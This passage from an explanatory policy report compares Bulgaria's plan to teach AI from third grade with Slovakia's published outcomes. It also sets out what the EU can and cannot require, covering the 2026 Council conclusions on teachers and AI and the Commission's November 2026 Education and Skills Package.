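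Bulgaria stands out more for not having published its learning outcomes than for starting in third grade. Slovakia's outcomes are public, so teachers and parents can read what a child should be able to do by the end of third grade and object to any part of it. Accounts of the Bulgarian draft list only general skills and don't specify whether nine-year-olds would use a chatbot, as the Slovak text does.

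### What can the EU require?

The EU can't require Bulgaria to teach AI in third grade or forbid it from doing so. Under the EU treaties, member states are responsible for organising education and deciding what schools teach, as the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026) acknowledges. The AI Act and the GDPR do bind Bulgaria, but they govern how schools use AI and pupils' data.

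Ministers from the EU member states agreed a common position on 11 May 2026. The Council of the EU's conclusions on teachers and AI (2026) "invite" governments to include AI literacy in teacher training, involve teachers in creating and evaluating AI initiatives, and take account of AI's effect on teachers' workload. They also invite governments to promote tools that are designed for education and suited to the learner's age. The conclusions carry political weight but impose no legal duty.

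The conclusions contain no starting grade and no request to add AI to the curriculum. They include a warning that excessive and aimless use of screens and AI tools can disorient young learners and sometimes hinder concentration and the learning of skills. Bulgaria's minister could cite the text in support of training teachers now and deciding on third grade later.

Ministers also want Europe to depend less on AI tools from elsewhere, but in Bulgaria the platform's lessons come from Intel and pupils mostly use ChatGPT and Gemini. A school model based on BgGPT would fit that aim better, provided it was good enough for teachers to prefer it.

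On 19 November the ministers approved further conclusions, this time on the AI skills people need at every stage of life, according to the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026).

### The Commission's November proposals

The European Commission presented its Education and Skills Package on 5 November 2026. Its two main proposals are Council recommendations, one on basic skills and one on the teaching profession. Such recommendations are not binding even after member states approve them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026). Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026) reported that both still awaited adoption on the day of the launch. Duma, citing BTA, described the package as a proposal for "legislative changes", which could lead Bulgarian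 readers to expect a new EU law on AI in schools.

| Measure | Status | Possible use for Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy outcomes by age, with advice on assessment | The Commission will develop them | A model for the end of fourth grade |
| AI literacy certificate | Pilot from 2027–28 | None for third grade, since it is for 15-year-olds |
| Recommendation on the teaching profession | Proposed, non-binding | Support for giving teachers a say in how they use AI |
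| Healthy Screens Pledge | The Commission will propose it | Common advice for schools and parents on screen time |
| Shared body for school AI and digital services | Set up on 3 November by eight countries | Shared tools, if Bulgaria is or becomes a member |

Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) gives the age for the certificate. The Brussels Times and EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026) describe the other measures.

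The package is at least as much about reading and maths as about AI. In the EU, 33.9 percent of 15-year-olds underachieve in maths and 31.3 percent in reading. If the ministry cut Bulgarian or maths lessons to make room for AI, it would be working against the package's first priority, unless pupils also practised reading and calculation in the AI lessons.

The outcomes by age are the most useful part for Bulgaria because they would add the ages missing from the Commission and OECD's AI literacy framework. The new outcomes have no known publication date. If they appear before Bulgaria finishes its curricula, the ministry could check its fourth-grade list against them. The Slovak list is already available for the same comparison.
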